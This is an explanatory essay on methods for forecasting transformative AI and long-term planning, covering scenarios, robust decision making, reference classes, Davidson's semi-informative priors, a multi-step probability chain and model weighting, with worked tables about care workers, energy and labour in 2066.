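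The scenario described a faster future than the one Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most likely, though many readers took its title as a forecast. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030 when the scenario came out. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the slightly easier "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Still, the group named proper signposts. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. A member of the group wrote at Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the story than when the group graded it, and that value seemed about on track. A third signpost, AI that completes three-week programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, may be impossible to check, because METR's tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16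 hours.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Four scenarios, or one very detailed one, cover a tiny part of what could happen. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed using computers to examine hundreds or even millions of scenarios. They asked which actions today fit people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* (2018) describes the aim of their method, robust decision making, as making good decisions without good predictions.

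The care example shows, on a small scale, how scenarios are built. The number of carers needed in 2066 depends on how many people need daily help and how many carers are needed for every ten of them. Today's planners might accept any figure from 600,000 to a million people, and from two to five carers for every ten. The table gives the number of carers needed, in thousands, in twenty possible futures.

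| People who need daily help | 2 carers per ten | 3 per ten | 4 per ten | 5 per ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| 700,000 | 140 | 210 | 280 | 350 |
| 800,000 | 160 | 240 | 320 | 400 |
| 900,000 | 180 | 270 | 360 | 450 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

A planner who relies on a single best guess, say 800,000 people and three carers per ten, would train 240,000 carers. That is the right number if the guess is correct, but too few in 11 of the 20 futures.

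Robust decision making starts by testing a plan in every scenario. A plan for 300,000 carers falls short in seven of them. The analyst then looks for what those seven have in common. In each, at least 700,000 people need help and machines do so little of the work that every ten people still need four or more carers, and neither condition alone is enough to make the plan fall short.

The analyst then revises the plan. The government could promise to check in 2050 how much machines are helping, and to train another 100,000 carers if ten people still need at least four carers. The revised plan fails in only two of the table's futures, both with at least 900,000 people and no help from machines. In three other futures, the extra carers turn out to be unnecessary. The government can now decide whether preventing the last two failures is worth the cost.

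Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend building such adjustments into policy from the start. Their example for climate change is a "safety valve" that ensures countries cut emissions but keeps the cost from rising too high.

Two failures in twenty does not mean a 10% chance of failure, because the futures in the table are not equally likely. The method also covers only the futures that somebody put into the model. If medicine abolishes frailty, or a war halves the workforce, the table will not include what actually happens. Running a million scenarios on a computer does not solve this problem if they all vary the same few quantities.

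### Decisions that can change, and decisions that can't

Because of the check in 2050, the government only has to know how good robots will be early enough to train people, rather than forty years ahead. When planners can revise a decision, a series of short forecasts can largely replace a long one.

Suppose a government will eventually have to change something by 40 units, and the cost of changing it in any year is the square of that year's change. Sudden changes are then much more expensive than gradual ones. With n years' warning, the government can spread the change evenly, and the total cost is:

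n × (40 ÷ n)² = 1,600 ÷ n

With one year's warning the cost is 1,600, with ten years' warning it is 160, and with forty years' warning it is 40. The first nine extra years save 1,440, and the next thirty save only 120. So although this rule favours early preparation, a reliable ten-year forecast provides most of the benefit of a reliable forty-year one and is much more likely to be achievable.

Short forecasts can't replace long ones when a choice is irreversible. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't bring back a plant that grew only there. Suppose the reservoir is worth $100 million now, or $90 million if the government waits ten years. Botanists have a 50% chance of finding a use for the plant that makes the valley worth $150 million. Building now is worth 100 − 0.5 × 150, or $25 million on average. Waiting lets the government build only if the plant proves useless, which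 is worth 0.5 × 90, or $45 million on average. Waiting is better even though the delay costs $10 million, because the government can still choose to keep the valley.

Waiting for better evidence can also have irreversible effects, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit in the meantime will still be in the air centuries later.

Signposts are also less useful when change is fast. In "AI 2027", the step from automated programming to superintelligence takes less than a year. If lawmakers need three years to pass and enforce a law, and they start when programming is automated, the law will come more than two years after superintelligence. To be in time, they would have to act on an earlier, less certain sign, or pass a law in advance that takes effect only when programming is automated.

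Planners can sometimes make a lasting choice easier to revise. A care home built this year may still be standing in 2066, but one with wide doors and ordinary apartments can be turned into housing if nobody needs the care.

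## How should a new argument be weighed against the record of past cases?

Flexible plans help when better evidence will arrive in time. Someone who has to decide now also needs a way to judge claims with no close precedent, such as the claim that machines will soon do most human work.

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. In the account quoted in *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, the expert replied that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had all taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The members dropped the subject, carried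 on, and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguished two ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case and the plan for it. The outside view ignores those details and looks at how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. In their example, a curriculum expert knew the record of other teams, yet first guessed that his own team would finish in no more than 30 months.

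In an excerpt in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman warns that the accuracy of the expert's second answer was surely a fluke and doesn't prove that the method works. He argues only that the record of a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly how large the answer should be, and may show that the inside view is far off.

Reference class forecasting suits road and rail projects because planners can compare a new project with many finished ones. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use it alongside their traditional methods. Someone forecasting a transformative technology has only two clear cases for comparison, farming and industry, and neither closely resembles a computer program.

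### Which past cases count?

Consider the claim that machines will be able to do nearly all human work by 2066. It fits at least three reference classes.

| What kind of claim is it? | Past cases | What the record suggests for the next forty years |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction that a new world is about to begin | Religious and political prophecies, nearly all wrong | A chance close to zero |
| An ambitious goal that a scientific field is pursuing | Many successes, often after decades of work | A chance well above zero |
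| An economic transformation | Farming and industry | Under 1%, or already overdue |

The last row has two answers because people can count time in years or in doublings of the economy. Two transformations in about 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, which makes the chance of another over forty years about 0.8%. But in his IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson measures eras of growth in doublings, and by that count another transformation is overdue.

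In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives a much more distant forecast than in his essay. He puts human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several, partly because he compares today's excitement with earlier booms in AI. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since something else could transform the economy first. But the essay names machine intelligence as the most likely cause of that transformation, so a planner would prepare for a very different century depending on which of the two they read.

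Critics object that the choice of reference class determines the forecast. For example, a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has a version of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid it by relying on judgment instead of statistics.

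One objection to relying on the record is that some classes of past cases are badly drawn. Prophecies of a new world have a dismal record partly because people don't count the successes as prophecies. Someone in 1800 who expected steam engines to change how everyone lived would have been right, but would be left out of the record. Repeated failure also doesn't mean that the next prophecy has no chance of being right. The failures do show that many people have been completely convinced and wrong, which is a good reason to give little weight to a forecaster's conviction, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular machine will work.

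Another reply is to use the term "outside view" less loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists eight things people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and finding an idea too weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on his lists of both outside and inside views. Kokotajlo says an argument from a few loosely similar cases is an analogy, and the good reputation of forecasts from large classes of closely similar cases is no reason to trust it. By this standard, all three rows of the table are closer to analogies.

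A more practical response is to use several classes at once and see how far apart their answers are.

### Counting the years without success

Davidson took this approach for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what that person could reasonably believe about when AGI would arrive. By AGI he meant a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

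Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting the sunrise. If the sun has risen on each of N mornings, the rule puts the chance that it rises on the next at (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). It adds two imaginary mornings, one with a sunrise and one without, so that a few sunrises in a row don't make the next one certain. Davidson applied the same rule to AI's 64 years of failure up to 2020, which gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

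Davidson thought these figures were much too high, because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Difficult research projects almost never go that well. So he let the number of imaginary failures vary from one to any number B, which makes the chance of success in the first year 1 ÷ (1 + B).

After t failed years, the chance of failing again next year is (B + t) ÷ (B + t + 1). For the year after, it is (B + t + 1) ÷ (B + t + 2), and so on. In the product of n such fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (B + t) ÷ (B + t + n). The chance of at least one success within the next n years is therefore:

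n ÷ (B + t + n)

At the start, when t is zero, the chance of AGI within B years is 50%. Setting B at 299 implies that a sensible person in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI by 2255. The table uses 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, and covers the following forty years.

| B | Chance of success in the first year | Even odds by, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1957 | 36% |
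| 49 | 1/50 | 2005 | 25% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 2055 | 19% |
| 299 | 1/300 | 2255 | 10% |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 2955 | 4% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI matter less than they seem to. They cut the yearly chance of success from 1/2 to 1/72 when B is 1, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 when B is 299. Someone who already expected AGI to take a long time learns little from seventy years without it. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast must come mostly from an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

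To choose B, he looked at four reference classes:

- **Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list is biased, and he allowed for that with a cautious estimate of 1/300 for the first year. He considers this class the most relevant.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Davidson assumed that there have been two, and that they are likelier in years when technology advances quickly. That puts the first-year chance below 1/130.
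- **Other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing.** If each had a high yearly chance, several revolutions should arrive every decade. He used this to set a rough upper limit of 1/100.
- **Famous unsolved problems in mathematics.** About one in 170 falls in any given year. This class has the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. The choice of class still affects his estimate, but within a limited range. That range corresponds to a 4% to 19% chance by 2066, which excludes both the "close to zero" estimate from the prophecy class and the claim that a transformation is overdue.

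The starting date has little effect on the forecast if years count in proportion to the technological progress people made in them. Davidson's central estimate gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers this only to about 3%, because technology hardly changed in most of the added years. If every year counted equally, the thousands of added years of failure would cut the chance to 0.2%.

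His choice of unit matters more. Besides calendar years, he counted growth in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop AI. Both have grown quickly, so each coming year contains many more attempts by these measures. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers' work and to 15% when he counts computing power.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, rejects it outright, arguing that a "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. This is right as a description of research, which isn't a series of random yearly draws. Davidson defends the formula as only a way to spread belief over possible dates, and says his inputs affect the answer far more than the formula does.

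### Does "no success yet" still describe AI?

Nobody had built AGI, as Davidson defines it, by October 2026. AI systems write programs and have earned gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad, but they can't yet do virtually every cognitive task as well as any human. So the formula counts 2025 as a failed year, just like 1975, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. A person who came out of isolation and looked at the two years would treat them differently.

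Davidson admits that his method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which many people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but it now probably makes them too low.

He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success begins very low, peaks, and then slowly declines. After a few decades, this version's results came within a factor of two of the simple formula's, because it also assumes no knowledge of how many steps remain, though an observer in 2026 has at least some idea.

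A forecaster can add the missing evidence by working with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI as capable as today's would be five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2066 as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 9, or 36%. If today's AI would be only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. The multiplier is a judgment, but stating it lets two people see whether they disagree about the historical record or about how much today's AI should change the estimate.

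A new argument can be weighed in the same way, by asking how often an equally convincing one would appear if its conclusion were false. People have argued persuasively for many revolutions that never came, so persuasiveness alone justifies a multiplier close to one. A working prototype justifies a much larger multiplier, because it is hard to produce for a technology that can't work. A forecaster who has already used the growth of computing to choose a higher starting figure can't use it again to justify a large multiplier, because that would count the same evidence twice.

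### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worked mostly from the inside view. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, to be completed by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
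| AI learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
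| Depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, but they set a very high standard for it. AI that replaced every driver, or warehouses with almost no human staff, would not be enough on their own. They still expect "stunning advancements" by 2043 and think transformative AGI is much more likely after that.

The third step lowers the total most. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second and guess that AGI will probably need something within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimate that today's computers are about 100,000 times less cost- and energy-efficient than the brain, and expect hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. By these estimates, AGI will be cheap enough only if it needs far less computing than a brain.

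One objection to multiplying the steps' separate chances is that the steps are linked. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each of five steps has a 90% chance and a hard one where each has a 10% chance. At the start, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easy world. Each success is evidence that the world is the easy one, so the chances of the five steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

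Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they took account of this. For example, in their figure for chips and electricity, they assume that industry builds factories and power plants far faster than today. They also argue that progress in one step can make another less likely, because rivals may attack a country that is close to AGI and frightened voters may demand regulation. Both points are fair. But their figures for the first three steps fall from 60% to 40% to 16%, even though better algorithms than expected should help with all three. This suggests that they allowed too little for success in one step making the next more likely.

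The other main objection is that the chain leaves out some routes to the outcome. It treats war only as a source of delay, although governments at war paid for radar and the atomic bomb. It also assumes AI will do little to speed up the later steps, such as designing chips and robots. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect that feedback. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered it and were pessimistic because chips are running into well-understood physical limits.

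Three years later, the software steps look more likely. Companies now train models by having them attempt huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems at once and rewarding correct answers. This is the kind of parallel learning that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the second step would require. This training works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, which it can't do for a decision whose results take a year to appear.

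The cost step also looks more likely. A leading AI chip rents for a few dollars an hour, so $25 rents about ten for an hour, which together do roughly 10^16 calculations a second. That is at the very bottom of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered probable. Yet AI systems already complete some programming tasks that take skilled people hours, usually for a small fraction of what those people would charge. Doing a person's whole job may still take much more computing.

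The evidence on the remaining steps is thinner. Robots still can't do ordinary housework reliably. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, a small example of the delays in the chain. No war has cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, but a 30% chance of a derailing war over twenty years works out to only about 5% over three, so three years without one were likely anyway.

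Even if the first three steps were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would still multiply to only 10%. Progress in software therefore can't settle this disagreement. A sceptic can accept all of it and still doubt that factories will produce enough robots and chips by 2043.

### Giving several models a vote

A forecaster who finds some truth in each of these approaches can combine them. Each model gets a weight w, which is the forecaster's confidence that it is the right one, and the weights add up to 100%. If p is the probability that a model gives to the event, the overall probability is:

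P = sum of w × p

The weights and most of the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Model | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2066 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is like other long research projects | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| AGI needs many difficult steps | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Recent progress in AI continues for years | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **22.5%** |

The forecaster thinks the third model is probably wrong, but it supplies 71% of the total. Dropping it and scaling up the other two weights would cut the total to about 8%. Doubling its weight to 40% and scaling the others down would raise the total to 37%. Cutting the second model's estimate from 5% to zero would lower the total by only 1.5 percentage points. The forecaster should therefore spend most of the available time on whether 20% is the right weight for the third model.

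The same thing happened in Davidson's own forecast. He gave a weight of 30% each to the versions that count years, researchers' work and computing, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and more than half of that came from the computing version. The estimate ranged from 1% with less optimistic inputs to 18% with more optimistic ones.

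The weight given to each model should change as evidence arrives. Suppose two models start with 50% each, and the chance of AGI arriving by now was 50% under the first and 5% under the second. AGI hasn't arrived, which was 50% likely under the first model and 95% likely under the second. The first model's weight falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, so it still counts toward the forecast, but less than before.

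The method's weakness is that people often invent the weights. Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who mix inside and outside views by intuition and believe that forecasting tournaments have shown this to be best practice. Davidson says he set his weights by intuition too. The formula can also be abused, because anyone can propose a model that makes some disaster nearly certain and demand a 20% weight for it. A model's weight should depend on evidence, such as a correct prediction where competing models were wrong.

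### An exercise for 2066

The same approach can be applied to the whole world of 2066 by describing four subjects in each of three futures. Under continued growth, trends stay close to those of recent decades. Under stagnation, today's improvements run out by the mid-2030s and nothing replaces them. Under machine-driven acceleration, the world changes at its present pace until 2046, and then machines that can do nearly all work make the economy and its energy use grow by 25% a year. The figures are rough calculations to show the scale of the differences.

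| | Continued growth | Stagnation | Machine-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | About 10 billion | About 10 billion | 10 to 12 billion, if medicine prevents most deaths after 2046 |
| **Energy use** (now 20 terawatts) | 36 terawatts, at 1.5% a year | 20 terawatts, so about a sixth less per person | About 2,300 terawatts |
| **Computing per dollar** | A million times today's, if it doubles every two years | About 30 times today's | A million times today's well before 2066, then perhaps near physical limits |
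| **Human labour** | Most adults work, in changed jobs and for higher pay | Most adults work, many of them caring for the old | Work provides only a small part of people's income |

Population varies least because most people alive in 2066 will be people alive today or their children, and even very powerful machines would not make children grow up faster. Energy use varies by a factor of more than a hundred.

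Labour is the hardest row to fill in, because better machines can raise wages or lower them. IEEE Spectrum compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Machines do the tasks under water, and people do the rest. In the 1920s the car industry took work from saddle makers and stable hands, whose pay fell, but it raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. That could change if machines came close to mastering a wide plateau of tasks, because a small further rise would then flood most of them at once. A few peaks might remain, such as serving rich people who want human waiters, and wages there could rise. But most income would go to owners, as in *The Age of Em*, whereas wages now make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

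The next step is to write down statements about 2066 and test each one against all three futures.

| Statement about 2066 | Growth | Stagnation | Acceleration | Holds in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 8 and 13 billion people are alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| More people are over 80 than in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Computing is cheaper than in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
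| Software does some paid writing and programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| The world uses more energy than in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Much of the carbon dioxide emitted by 2026 is still in the air | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Wages provide most people's income | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The statement about carbon dioxide seems as safe as the one about population, but a civilisation with a hundred times today's energy might be able to remove the gas. Even the first four statements depend on which futures we include. If we added Dator's "collapse" as a fourth column, war or famine could push the population below 8 billion, and computing could become more expensive if the chip factories closed.

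The other three statements need weights. Someone who gives growth 50%, stagnation 20% and acceleration 30% should put the chance that wages still provide most people's income at about 70%. Someone who gives acceleration only 5% should put that chance at about 95%. The two would agree on the first four rows, but they might give very different advice to a child choosing a career.
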